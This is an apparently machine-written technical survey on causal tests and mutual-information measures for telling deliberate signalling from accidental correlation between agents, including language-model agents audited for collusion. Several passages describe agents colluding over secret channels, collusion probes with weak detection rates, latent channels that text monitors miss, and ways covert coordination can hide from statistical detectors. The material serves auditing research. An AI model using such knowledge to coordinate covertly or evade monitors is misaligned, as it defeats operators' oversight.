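# Causal tests for telling deliberate signals between agents from accidental correlation

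## Messages, shared context and deliberate signals

Causal tests of signalling are experiments for finding out why one agent's messages correlate with another agent's behaviour. In this literature, an agent is anything that acts on what it observes, such as a person, a dog, a program that has learned a game by trial and error, or a language model that can call tools. When two agents keep making matching choices, one may be telling the other what to do, or it may be revealing information unintentionally. Both may also be reacting to the same facts, with no information passing between them. Records of past behaviour can look the same in all three cases.

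Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century, is the textbook case of information that travels without anyone deliberately sending it. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching his trainer, whose body language changed involuntarily and without his knowledge. The horse got his answers from the trainer, but it would be odd to say that the trainer was signalling.

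### Terms

The *sender* is the agent that produces a message, and the *receiver* is the agent whose behaviour may respond to it. When a friend waves a driver into a tight parking space, the friend is the sender and the driver is the receiver. The standard example among artificial agents is the referential game, described in Lazaridou and Baroni's *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020). The sender, a neural network, sees two photographs, such as a dog and a car, with one marked as the target. It sends one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The receiver, another network, gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one. Both networks earn a reward if the receiver picks the target. The symbols start with no assigned meaning and acquire one over many rounds of play.

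A *channel* is any path by which one agent's output can reach another. A telephone line is a channel, and so is a thin wall through which one neighbour hears the other's television. Artificial agents can reach each other through text, actions, the delay before a reply, or internal vectors that one model passes directly to another. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studies channels made of such vectors, which humans cannot read directly. An auditor who monitors all the text may therefore miss other channels.

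*Shared context* is everything that both agents have access to apart from the message. Two strangers may open their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. Two copies of one language model have the same weights and training, and often the same prompt and record of earlier events, so they can make the same choice without communicating.

A *cue* is a feature of an agent that others can read, though the agent does not produce it for that purpose. A *signal* is a message or act that an agent produces because of its effect on a receiver. *The Indexical Voice*, on communication in humans and other primates, describes cues as information "given off" and signals as information "given". Biologists base the distinction on evolutionary history. In *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, Smit (2016) gives a predator's height as an example of a cue. Evolution did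 not select the height for its effect on prey, but prey may respond to it because height can correlate with danger. Under the definition Smit takes from Scott-Phillips, an act is a signal only if it evolved because of its effect on others and the response to it also evolved. A push is not a signal, because the pushed animal has no adaptation for moving when pushed.

Cues can turn into signals. According to Smit, a dog's bared teeth at first just preceded a bite, and other animals could use them to get away in time. Selection then acted on both the dogs and the other animals until teeth-baring became a separate threat display. Training can play the same role for artificial agents. The symbols in the referential game are signals in this sense, because the reward depends on where the receiver points.

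Subliminal learning may be an AI example of a cue. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) re-examines it. A teacher model prompted to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences sometimes develops a preference for cats too, although the numbers never mention them. Nothing in the set-up encourages the teacher to pass on the preference. The example needs some caution because training on a message is a stronger influence than reading one, and the later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method.

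A *deliberate signal* is a narrower category still, in which the sender itself selects the message for its expected effect on the receiver. A dinner guest sends one when he looks pointedly at the clock so that his wife will start saying goodbye. The dog's signal need not be deliberate, because natural selection alone may have selected it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a plausible case among language models in *Colosseum*. They prompted some agents in a simulated classroom to pursue their own joint reward, and one agent told its partner over a secret channel that it would prank the teacher and asked the partner to back it up. This reads like a deliberate signal, but the wording of a message cannot by itself establish why the sender produced it, and philosophers disagree about what intention requires.

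### The causal diagram

In a causal diagram with shared context C, message M and receiver's action A, an arrow from one point to another means that the first helps to determine the second. Shared context often influences both the message and the action, so there are arrows from C to M and from C to A. The tester wants to know whether there is also an arrow from M to A. Observing that M and A are correlated does not settle this, because the two arrows from C are enough to produce the correlation.

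An intervention can settle the question. It sets a variable's value through an outside process that overrides the variable's usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob controls the gas, the gas feeds the flame and the flame cooks the meat. If somebody pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, they set the flame regardless of the knob's position. The meat cooks, but the knob doesn't move. In the causal diagram, the intervention removes every arrow into the flame and keeps the arrows out of it.

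Setting the message M directly cuts the arrow to it from the common cause C. If the action A still varies with the message, C cannot be the explanation, so there must be a path from M to A. P(A | M = m) is the probability of an action when the tester *observes* message m, and P(A | do(M = m)) is its probability when the tester *sets* the message to m. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that if a common cause produces the whole correlation, observing the message helps predict the action but setting it does not, so P(A | do(M = m)) = P(A).

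The same entry gives Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions for an intervention, which are easy to apply to messages. The tester's procedure must completely determine the message. It must not affect the action except through the message, as it would if the receiver were also told that its messages had been tampered with. It must not depend on anything that separately influences the action, so replacing messages only in the hard cases makes the comparison unreliable. It must also leave the action's other causes unchanged. For language models, Zhang and Emu specify that this means keeping the receiver's own context, weights, prompt template and decoding procedure fixed while the message changes.

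### One coin, three worlds

A toy example separates the possibilities. In each round, someone tosses a fair coin, the sender then sends a message of 1 or 0, and the receiver chooses action 1 or 0. The message and the action are always both 1 after heads and both 0 after tails.

In world 1 the coin is public, and the sender and receiver both look at it. The sender copies the result into its message. The receiver ignores the message and copies the result from the coin into its action.

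In world 2, only the sender sees the coin. Because of how the sender works, its output varies with the coin, much as a poker player's hands may shake when the cards are good. The sender gains nothing from this, but the receiver has noticed the pattern and learned to follow it.

In world 3 the coin is again private, but the sender wants the receiver's action to match it. The sender emits 1 on heads and 0 on tails because it expects the receiver to do what the message indicates.

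| | World 1: public coin | World 2: leaked coin | World 3: chosen message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the coin | Sender and receiver | Sender only | Sender only |
| Why heads produces message 1 | The sender copies a public fact | By-product of how the sender works | The sender expects message 1 to bring about action 1 |
| What the receiver acts on | The coin | The message | The message |
| Message and action match | Always | Always | Always |
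| A tester flips the message | Action stays the same | Action flips | Action flips |
| The receiver starts reading messages in reverse, and the sender can learn this | Sender carries on as before | Sender carries on as before | Sender switches its messages |

Any statistic that uses only messages and actions has the same value in all three worlds. For example, the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is exactly one bit in each. Recording how the coin landed does not distinguish the worlds either, because once the coin is known, neither the message nor the action has any variation left to correlate. Knowing who could see the coin does help. If the receiver definitely could not see it, the receiver must have got the information that determined its action some other way.

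Flipping the message distinguishes world 1, the public coin, from the other two worlds. P(A = 1 | M = 1) is 1 in all three, but P(A = 1 | do(M = 1)) is one half in world 1 and 1 in the others. Flipping cannot distinguish the leaked coin from the chosen message, because it replaces whatever the sender did. The result then depends only on the receiver, which is identical in those two worlds.

To tell a sender that leaks information from one that chooses its messages for their effect, the tester has to change that effect and see whether the sender adjusts. Suppose the receiver begins to treat 1 as 0 and 0 as 1. The leaking sender keeps sending the same message for each coin result, so the receiver's actions are now the opposite of the coin. The deliberate sender starts to send 0 on heads, and the actions match the coin again. The two senders now differ in how their messages relate to the coin.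 Message and action are opposed in both cases after the reversal, so a tester who recorded only those two would miss the difference again.

The idea behind the reversal comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts something as an agent, roughly, if it would change its behavior when its actions began to have different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe got wider. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there does qualify, since it will go left if somebody moves the cheese there permanently and the mouse can find this out. A sender that never learns of the reversal will carry on as before even in world 3, so in that case its failure to switch is not evidence either way.

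Kenton and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning policy generally will not adapt once frozen, whereas the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They therefore count the training process as the agent, and generally not the frozen policy. By the definition above, a frozen sender is sending signals if its messages exist because training rewarded their effect, but it is doubtful that those signals are deliberate. Language models are a less clear case because a model with fixed weights may still change its behavior when its prompt contains the relevant information.

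### What a tester may claim

Evidence about messages can support claims of rather different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. Dependence. The messages vary with what the sender observes or does, or with what the receiver does. All three worlds pass.
2. Influence. Setting the message to something else changes the receiver's behaviour. Worlds 2 and 3 pass.
3. Use of specific content. The receiver responds to what is in this particular message, and not merely to the fact that a message arrived. Worlds 2 and 3 pass this as well, because the flip swaps one ordinary message for another.
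4. A private code. The intended partner can get something out of the message that an outsider, put in the same position without the partner's private instructions or history, cannot. None of the worlds as described needs one.
5. Deliberate use. The sender selected the message for its expected effect. Only world 3 passes.

Messages can depend on what the sender will do without influencing the receiver, and this has happened in experiments. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained game-playing agents whose messages predicted the sender's own next action even when the experimenters scrambled every message before delivery. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) studies language models that exchange numbers while playing simple games, and likewise tests separately whether the receivers' decisions depend on the numbers they get. The decisions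 were associated with features of numbers that other agents had generated, whereas random numbers in the same format did not change them. This suggests that the messages influenced decisions but does not establish it, because in repeated games the history of earlier rounds could shape both a message and the reply to it.

Experiments also show a gap between a message's influence and the effect of its content. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) defines one effect as the receiver's accuracy with the real message minus its accuracy with no message, and another as its accuracy with the real message minus its accuracy with a message from a different example. Zhang and Emu make a similar comparison and find that the effect of receiving a message at all and the effect of its content can offset each other, so the channel can seem unimportant if only the total is measured.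 On 100 school mathematics problems, passing a message to a small model, Qwen3-4B, lowered accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point. A message about a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them.

The claims are listed in order of ambition, but a more ambitious claim does not always include the less ambitious ones. World 3 has deliberate use without a private code. Conversely, Lazaridou and Baroni describe networks that succeed at a shared task with very opaque codes, which emerged from training on the task reward. Even statistical dependence can be hidden. If the sender and receiver of world 3 share a secret sequence of random bits, and the sender flips its message whenever the bit is 1, then messages and actions look statistically unrelated to anyone without the sequence, even though flipping a message still flips the action.

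### Why auditors need the distinction

Developers increasingly build applications from several language-model agents that talk to each other, and some of those agents might work together towards an end that the operator never approved. The right response depends on why the agents' behaviour is correlated. Two agents that agree because they read the same evidence have done nothing wrong, and an auditor who treats agreement as collusion will raise many false alarms. If one agent unintentionally leaks information that another exploits, closing the leak should be enough. That probably won't stop an agent that chooses its messages for their effect, because it still has a reason to send them and may look for another channel.

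Current audits mostly do not establish that agents use a channel deliberately. Nakamura and colleagues gave a secret channel to pairs of agents with ordinary cooperative prompts, and compared the results with a control in which all agents talked in public. The pair's advantage over the other agents rose in 11 of 19 models. If the channel had no effect, random variation would produce a rise in about half of the models, so that count is weak evidence on its own. The researchers say that they infer collusion from behaviour, not from intent. They also found that agents would plan in text to collude but then often choose actions that were not collusive, which they call "collusion on paper", so even a deliberate message may have no effect.

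Monitors that use a model's internal activations face the same problem. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that take these activations as input, on committees of agents that debate and then vote. Earlier tests had compared agents instructed to collude with honest agents given no such instruction, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random colluder above a random non-colluder, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One published probe scored 0.46 at distinguishing colluders from refusers. A probe trained on refusers scored 1.00, but dropped to 0.61 when the experimenters removed the instruction from the context. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that some of this drop may come from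 the unfamiliar kind of input.

They then gave agents identical prompts and let each decide whether to join in. A probe trained on these choices separated the agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision itself. The probe is still a poor alarm, since it caught 45% of the attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

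## Mutual information between messages and behaviour

Outside auditors often lack the access to a model's internals that they would need to read its activations. Logs of messages and actions are easier to get. The usual statistic for such logs is mutual information, which detects any kind of statistical dependence, so the tester doesn't need to know beforehand what the messages mean. If a seller always raises its price after receiving the word "umbrella", mutual information detects the pattern as well as it would if the word were "raise".

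### Definition and a worked example

The entropy of an action, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how uncertain an observer is about it. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 1 bit if the logarithm has base 2, or about 0.69 nats if it is a natural logarithm. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the message reduces that uncertainty:

I(M; A) = H(A) − H(A | M) = Σ p(m, a) log [ p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a)) ]

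The sum covers every pair of a message m and an action a. The fraction compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if messages and actions were independent. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) writes the same quantity as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the actual probability distribution over pairs is from the one independence would give. Mutual information is zero if the variables are independent and positive otherwise, and it can't exceed the entropy of either variable. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable affects the other.

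Conditional mutual information is the same calculation done separately for each value of some context C and then averaged:

I(M; A | C) = Σ p(c) I(M; A | C = c)

To see the two come apart, take world 1, with its public coin, and make the agents a little careless. The sender misreports the coin in 10% of rounds. The receiver, which still ignores the message, misreads the coin in 10% of rounds, independently of the sender's mistakes. Over 200 rounds the expected counts are:

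| Message, action | Heads | Tails | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| 1, 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 0, 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 81 | 82 |

Over all rounds, each message and each action occurs half the time, so if they were independent, each pair would have a probability of 0.25. Instead, the matching pairs have a probability of 0.41 each, and the others 0.09 each. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.41 × log₂(0.41/0.25) + 2 × 0.09 × log₂(0.09/0.25), or 0.585 − 0.265 = 0.32 bits.

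In the rounds with heads, message 1 occurs 90% of the time, and so does action 1. If they were independent, they would occur together in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of these rounds, which matches the table. The other three message-action pairs also match, so every fraction in the formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0. The same holds for tails, so the conditional mutual information is 0 and all of the original 0.32 bits came from the coin.

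### Speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination

Researchers who train agents by trial and error mostly use two versions of mutual information. *Speaker consistency* is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It measures positive signalling, meaning that the sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Instantaneous coordination* is the mutual information between one agent's message and another agent's next action. It is meant to measure positive listening, meaning that the receiver's behaviour changes because of the message.

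Published values of speaker consistency are hard to compare because the formulas differ. Jaques and colleagues used an early one in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). For each message, they divided the entropy of the actions that went with it by the largest possible entropy and subtracted the result from 1. They did the same for the messages that went with each action, then added everything up with a weight of one half. This rewards a one-to-one match between messages and actions, but all messages count equally, so a message sent only once gets a perfect score. Lowe and colleagues use plain mutual information. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) divides mutual information by the average entropy of messages and actions, which gives a perfect one-to-one code a score of 1.

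*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two variants of instantaneous coordination. One compares the sender's message with the receiver's next action, and the other compares the sender's current action with the receiver's next action. Both average over time steps and then take the maximum over pairs of agents. In a large group, the maximum will tend to come from a pair whose value is inflated by noise, so a high value is weaker evidence of coordination than it would be for two agents chosen in advance.

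Both measures cover only one step ahead, so they may miss a message that changes what the receiver does five moves later. Speaker consistency will also miss truthful reports of what the sender has seen if those reports are unrelated to what the sender does next.

### Errors in both directions

Instantaneous coordination is not a reliable sign of whether agents are influencing each other or acting independently, although *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* treats high values as a sign of influence and low values as a sign of independence.

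The original world 1 is a counterexample to the first claim because it has a full bit of instantaneous coordination but no influence. In their summary of metrics, Lowe and colleagues also list instantaneous coordination as sufficient evidence of positive listening. This is true only if nothing else makes the message and the receiver's action vary together, which is a strong assumption when both agents see the same game.

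The second inference fails if the meaning of a message depends on context. Suppose the sender transmits a private random bit, and the receiver's action is the exclusive-or of that bit and a fair public coin, so the action matches the message after tails and is the opposite after heads. After either message, the action is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mutual information between message and action is exactly zero. But flipping any message flips the action. Conditioning on the coin recovers the full bit, because the message then determines the action.

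Lowe and colleagues describe an ordinary game in which instantaneous coordination fails to detect communication. Two agents play with a payoff table that changes randomly every round, and agent 1 always truthfully announces its next action. Agent 2 looks at the payoffs and picks the best response to the announcement. Over many random tables, action 1 and action 2 are each the best response equally often, so the expected instantaneous coordination between agent 1's messages and agent 2's actions is zero, even though agent 2 uses every announcement.

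### Estimating information from a limited log

These examples used exact probabilities, but a real tester has only counts from N rounds. The simplest estimate, called the *plug-in estimate*, uses the observed frequencies in the formula, and it is too high on average. Even if messages and actions are independent, chance will make the counts show a slight dependence, and since mutual information can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out.

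For r messages and c actions that are in fact independent, the plug-in estimate averages roughly

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N) nats.

This is because 2N times the estimate is the likelihood-ratio statistic for testing independence. With enough data, that statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

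With 10 messages, 8 actions and 100 rounds, the formula gives a bias of 9 × 7 / 200, or about 0.3 nats. A message can carry at most ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, of information about eight equally likely actions. An auditor who doesn't correct for the bias would therefore conclude that the messages explain about 15% of the receiver's behaviour when they explain none of it. The formula slightly underestimates the bias here because it assumes that every cell of the table has plenty of entries, and there are only 100 rounds for 80 cells. If all messages and actions are equally common, the exact average is nearer 0.38 nats.

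Conditioning on context makes this bias worse. Splitting the rounds by a public coin leaves half as many for each table, which roughly doubles the bias, to about 0.6 nats. Splitting much more finely can instead make the estimate too low. Language-model agents rarely see exactly the same prompt and history twice, and a context that occurs only once adds nothing to the plug-in estimate because it has no variation. A conditional estimate of zero may therefore mean only that the log contained no repeated contexts.

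Other measures of difference have a similar bias. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, compares samples of five replies from the same receiver. If a receiver picks between two actions by tossing a fair coin, the share of replies for each action will differ by about 25 percentage points on average between two samples, even if nothing has changed, while a receiver that always picks the same action will show no difference. Denamganaï therefore estimates this noise floor separately for each receiver and subtracts it.

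#### Shuffle tests

A shuffle test does not need a formula for the bias. The tester keeps the actions in order, shuffles the messages and computes the mutual information again. Shuffling preserves how often each message and action occurs but removes any real connection between them. The tester repeats this, say, 999 times. If nine of the shuffled values are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%.

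Shuffling assumes that the rounds are interchangeable. If both the messages and the actions drift over time, because both agents are still learning or because prices are rising everywhere, the real log will show more mutual information than the shuffled ones even if the agents do not affect each other. Reassigning whole games instead of single rounds helps if the games are independent. To test conditional dependence, the tester shuffles only among rounds with the same context. Even a tiny p-value only rules out chance, and World 1 would pass a shuffle test after a few dozen rounds.

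#### Messages too large for a table

Counting is hopeless if the message is a paragraph of text or a vector with thousands of entries, since no message ever occurs twice. One alternative is to train a model q to predict some variable X from the message and use the *variational lower bound*:

I(M; X) ≥ H(X) + E[ log q(X | M) ]

The second term is minus the predictor's average logarithmic loss. Suppose X is whether the sender's own answer to a maths problem was correct, and half the answers were correct. Then H(X) is 0.69 nats. If the predictor has an average loss of 0.50 nats on messages it wasn't trained on, the messages carry at least 0.19 nats of information about correctness. The bound equals the true value only if q gives the correct probabilities, and a worse predictor gives a lower figure. Scoring the predictor on fresh messages is important because a large enough model can memorise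 the ones it was trained on.

Zhang and Emu follow this approach in their audit of vectors passed between language models. Their main sender variable is whether the sender's answer is correct. They use cross-fitting, which tests a predictor on each part of the data after training it on the rest, and compare the result with one from permuted labels. They interpret the estimates as finite-sample lower bounds, not as measurements of everything the channel carries. A positive result is therefore fairly good evidence that the information is there, but a result near zero may only mean that the predictor was too weak to find it.

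If X is a large vector, H(X) is usually unknown and the tester needs a different bound. Zhang and Emu mention that estimators of mutual information trade bias against variance. One common type trains a model to pick out the true partner of a message from K candidates. Its estimates are stable but can never exceed ln K, or 4.6 nats with 100 candidates, so they are too low when the true mutual information is higher. Estimators without that ceiling typically average the exponentials of a learned score, so a few rare examples can dominate the average and the result may change a lot from one sample to the next.

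### The matrix-game experiments

Even a perfect estimate of speaker consistency shows only that the messages are informative. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the receiver may still be ignoring them, and Lowe and colleagues showed in 2019 that this happens in practice. Their agents were tiny neural networks, far simpler than today's language models, but the small set-up let the researchers trace the source of the correlation.

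Two agents play a matrix game, in which each agent has a table giving its reward for every combination of their actions. Both agents can see both tables, and their interests overlap only partly. Each agent sends one symbol, in random order, and then both act simultaneously. Sending a symbol carries no penalty. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 and 10 symbols respectively. The agents trained over 250,000 games with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm.

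With the same payoffs in every round, the agents never learned to communicate. In games where their interests partly coincided, each agent settled on a single action, so its messages could carry no information about what it would do. Speaker consistency was 0.000 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different venues.

The researchers then drew new random payoffs for every round, which makes it harder to guess what the other agent will do. Speaker consistency was then clearly positive, at 0.202 in the smallest game. If the figures are in nats, as the paper's entropy values suggest, the maximum possible uncertainty about the sender's next action is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the message removed up to about 30% of it. Plots of the learned behaviour also showed one agent apparently announcing its move. Messages chosen at random scored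 0.001, 0.008 and 0.016 in the three sizes of game. The bias formula predicts about 0.0015, 0.0075 and 0.03 for 1,000 test games. The last prediction is too high, perhaps because the agents seldom used some of the eight actions.

It would be natural to conclude that the agents had learned to tell each other their plans. To check, the researchers trained new agents under three altered conditions. In the first, both agents received a random symbol in place of whatever the other had sent, so no message could affect anything. In the second, the message part of the network got no training of its own. In the third, each agent had one network for its actions and a completely separate one for its messages. Speaker consistency came out as follows:

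| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made practically no difference to speaker consistency or to rewards. In the smallest game, the reward was 1.43 by default and 1.42 with scrambling. Training can't have produced the correlation under scrambling by rewarding the messages' effect on the receiver, because the scrambled messages had no such effect.

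In a direct test of the default agents, changing the messages had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89.3% of games with two actions, 97.9% of those with four and 99.9% of those with eight. The messages therefore had some influence in about a tenth of the two-action games, far less than one would infer from speaker consistency.

#### Why the messages were informative

In the default design, an agent's action and message come from the same hidden layers, with a separate final layer for each. The final action layer can only draw straight boundaries, so training pushes the hidden layers to group inputs by the action the agent will take. The final message layer receives the same groups and also draws straight boundaries. Even if these boundaries are random, they will tend to put different groups on different sides, so the agent will tend to send different messages for different intended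 actions. Lowe and colleagues plotted the activations of the last hidden layer on 100 games and found this grouping in the shared network but not in the separate message network.

The claim that speaker consistency completely disappears with separate networks seems slightly too strong, because it is still 0.124 in the game with four actions, well above the 0.008 that random messages produce. Part of the remaining correlation may come from the payoff tables, which both networks still take as input, since two different functions of the same input are often correlated.

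The agents didn't learn to exploit these accidental hints about each other's moves. To test whether the hints were of any use, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the other agent's action with and without its message. Leaving out the message barely reduced accuracy, because the classifiers could already predict the action about as well from the payoff tables. In terms of conditional information, the message was informative about the sender's action but added little once the payoffs were known.

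The agents thus combine the leaking sender of world 2 with the inattentive receiver of world 1. The same pattern appeared when agents played repeatedly, remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm, A2C. In this setting, speaker consistency in the smallest game was 0.169 by default, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

Lowe and colleagues conjecture that speaker consistency can arise by accident whenever an agent's actions and messages depend on shared layers, though they don't claim that this will be common. A language model normally writes its messages and chooses its actions with the same weights, so it would be unwise to treat high speaker consistency in a language model as evidence of communication. But the matrix-game experiments don't show how much of that consistency would be accidental.

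### Information between actions as evidence of collusion

An auditor who doesn't know which channel the agents are using, or can't read it, can measure the mutual information between the agents' actions instead. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, propose this for competitive games that forbid players to share information. They report that it detects varying levels of collusion in repeated games of Rock Paper Scissors, where players move simultaneously, and that an extended version is also effective in poker, where players take turns and can't see each other's cards. The method is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the details of the game or on finding the secret channel.

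However, the method works only if the actions vary. If two sellers secretly agree to charge 100 and never change their prices, the mutual information between those prices is zero. An unconditional measure can also miss colluders whose responses to each other's signals depend on context, for the same reason that it can miss the exclusive-or receiver.

False alarms are probably the more serious difficulty. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) divides the usual concept of collusion into a secret agreement, an intention to work together and a benefit at someone else's expense. The paper sets intention aside and judges agents by whether their actions do harm, but also requires them to communicate in some way. Dependence between actions doesn't establish any of these conditions. Denamganaï makes a similar criticism of several existing detectors, including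 the one by Bonjour and colleagues. The statistical signal can be present without any partner acting on a hidden message, so the detector may flag exchanges where there is no collusion.

Suppose two Rock Paper Scissors players separately learn to beat a third, whose habits change from week to week. When he favours rock, they both play paper, and when he favours scissors, they both play rock. Over the season, their moves will have considerable mutual information even though they have never communicated. Similarly, in many forms of poker, honest players may well fold together because they see the same cards on the table and the same raise from an opponent. An auditor can compare a suspicious pair with honest players of the same game, but this only helps if the honest players had similar skills, training and information.

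Mohsin and Rahman included several such harmless explanations in their test set for collusion monitors. In some groups, agents coordinated honestly over a private channel. In others, agents openly stated a preference for one option, or commonly known costs pushed the whole group towards it. All of these could make the agents' votes depend on one another, and the auditor would need to know what the agents had seen in common to distinguish these cases from a conspiracy.

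## Coordination that comes from shared context

Two agents with enough in common can coordinate without exchanging messages. This may happen by accident, because the same facts lead both to the same choice, or on purpose, because each can work out what the other will probably do. An auditor who finds matching choices therefore needs to know how much matching to expect from shared context before attributing any of it to messages.

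### The common-cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general idea in *The Direction of Time* (1956). If two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause. One of his examples is a theatre company whose actors fall ill at the same time because they ate the same spoiled food. The common cause C *screens off* the events A and B from each other, which means that they are independent once C is held fixed:

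P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same equation holds for the cases in which C is absent.

Suppose the food is bad on 10% of days, and each of two actors has an 80% chance of falling ill on those days and a 5% chance on the rest. Each actor is then ill on 12.5% of days. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 1.6% of days, but both are ill on 6.6%. On days with good food, both are ill 0.25% of the time, which is 5% of 5%, so their illnesses are uncorrelated on those days.

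The principle has exceptions. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so bread tends to be expensive in years when the water is high, even though the two trends have separate causes. Drifting habits can mislead a shuffle test for the same reason.

### Focal points and correlated equilibrium

Shared context also helps agents who, unlike the actors, are trying to coordinate. Suppose two people who can't talk each choose a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize if the numbers match. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) points out that only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. They stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, and players succeed because they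 have a similar sense of what stands out and expect each other to rely on it. The players coordinate on purpose without sending a signal, so ruling out messages does not rule out deliberate coordination. Two sellers could settle on the same high round price this way.

Focal points are less useful when the agents need to take turns. A *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, uses an outside random device for this. The device draws a combination of actions with known probabilities and tells each player only its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. For player 1, with payoff u₁, this means that for every recommended action a and every alternative a′:

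Σ p(a, b) [ u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b) ] ≥ 0

where the sum covers the other player's possible recommendations b.

A traffic light is the standard example. Suppose a driver gets 1 for crossing while the other waits, 0 for waiting, and −10 for a collision. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal probability. If the other driver obeys the light, a driver who sees green does better by crossing (1 instead of 0), and a driver who sees red does better by waiting (0 instead of −10). Both therefore obey, and each earns 0.5 on average. Without the light, the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike is for each to cross with probability 1/11, which earns each of them 0 on average.

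The two drivers' actions have one bit of mutual information, though neither driver tells the other anything. American makers of electrical equipment rigged bids the same way in the 1950s, using a "phase of the moon" schedule that determined whose turn it was to bid low. They needed a prior agreement, but no message before each bid. An auditor who doesn't know which public fact serves as the schedule will have trouble telling such a scheme from secret messages.

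### What language-model agents share

Language-model agents usually have more in common than two people do. Their shared context has five main sources:

1. Public state. Two pricing agents see the same rival cut its price, and both follow.
2. Prompts. An operator gives every agent the same instructions, with the same options in the same order.
3. Interaction history. Both agents remember that they chose option B last time and that it worked.
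4. Training data. Models from different developers have read much of the same text and may find the same things salient.
5. Identical weights. Copies of one model respond similarly even to a situation that nobody has written about.

Shared training and weights differ from other kinds of shared context because they don't change between runs. Two copies of a model that always choose 50 agree every time, but their choices have no mutual information because they never vary. Copies with fixed dispositions make correlated choices across runs only when something else changes, such as the options in the prompt, and both respond to the change in the same way. Testers should therefore report how often agents agree as well as how strongly their choices correlate.

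### Agreement without a reason to agree

Aharon and colleagues measured how much models already agree before they try to coordinate. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had three versions. In "pick", the participant chose an option. In "guess", it tried to name the option a partner would choose. In "coordinate", both partners earned points only if they chose the same option. Participants have no reason to match anyone in "pick", so it is a good baseline.

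Their score is the probability that two randomly selected participants chose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and unanimous answers to a question with five options score 5. With plain prompts, the averages were:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models, same questions | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
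| Qwen models, same questions | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, same questions | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models, same questions | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People barely agreed unless they were asked to coordinate. With the chance score of 1 subtracted, their agreement in "pick" was less than a fifth of their agreement in "coordinate". For both families of models, the fraction was more than four-fifths, so the instruction to coordinate added fairly little to what the models would have done anyway.

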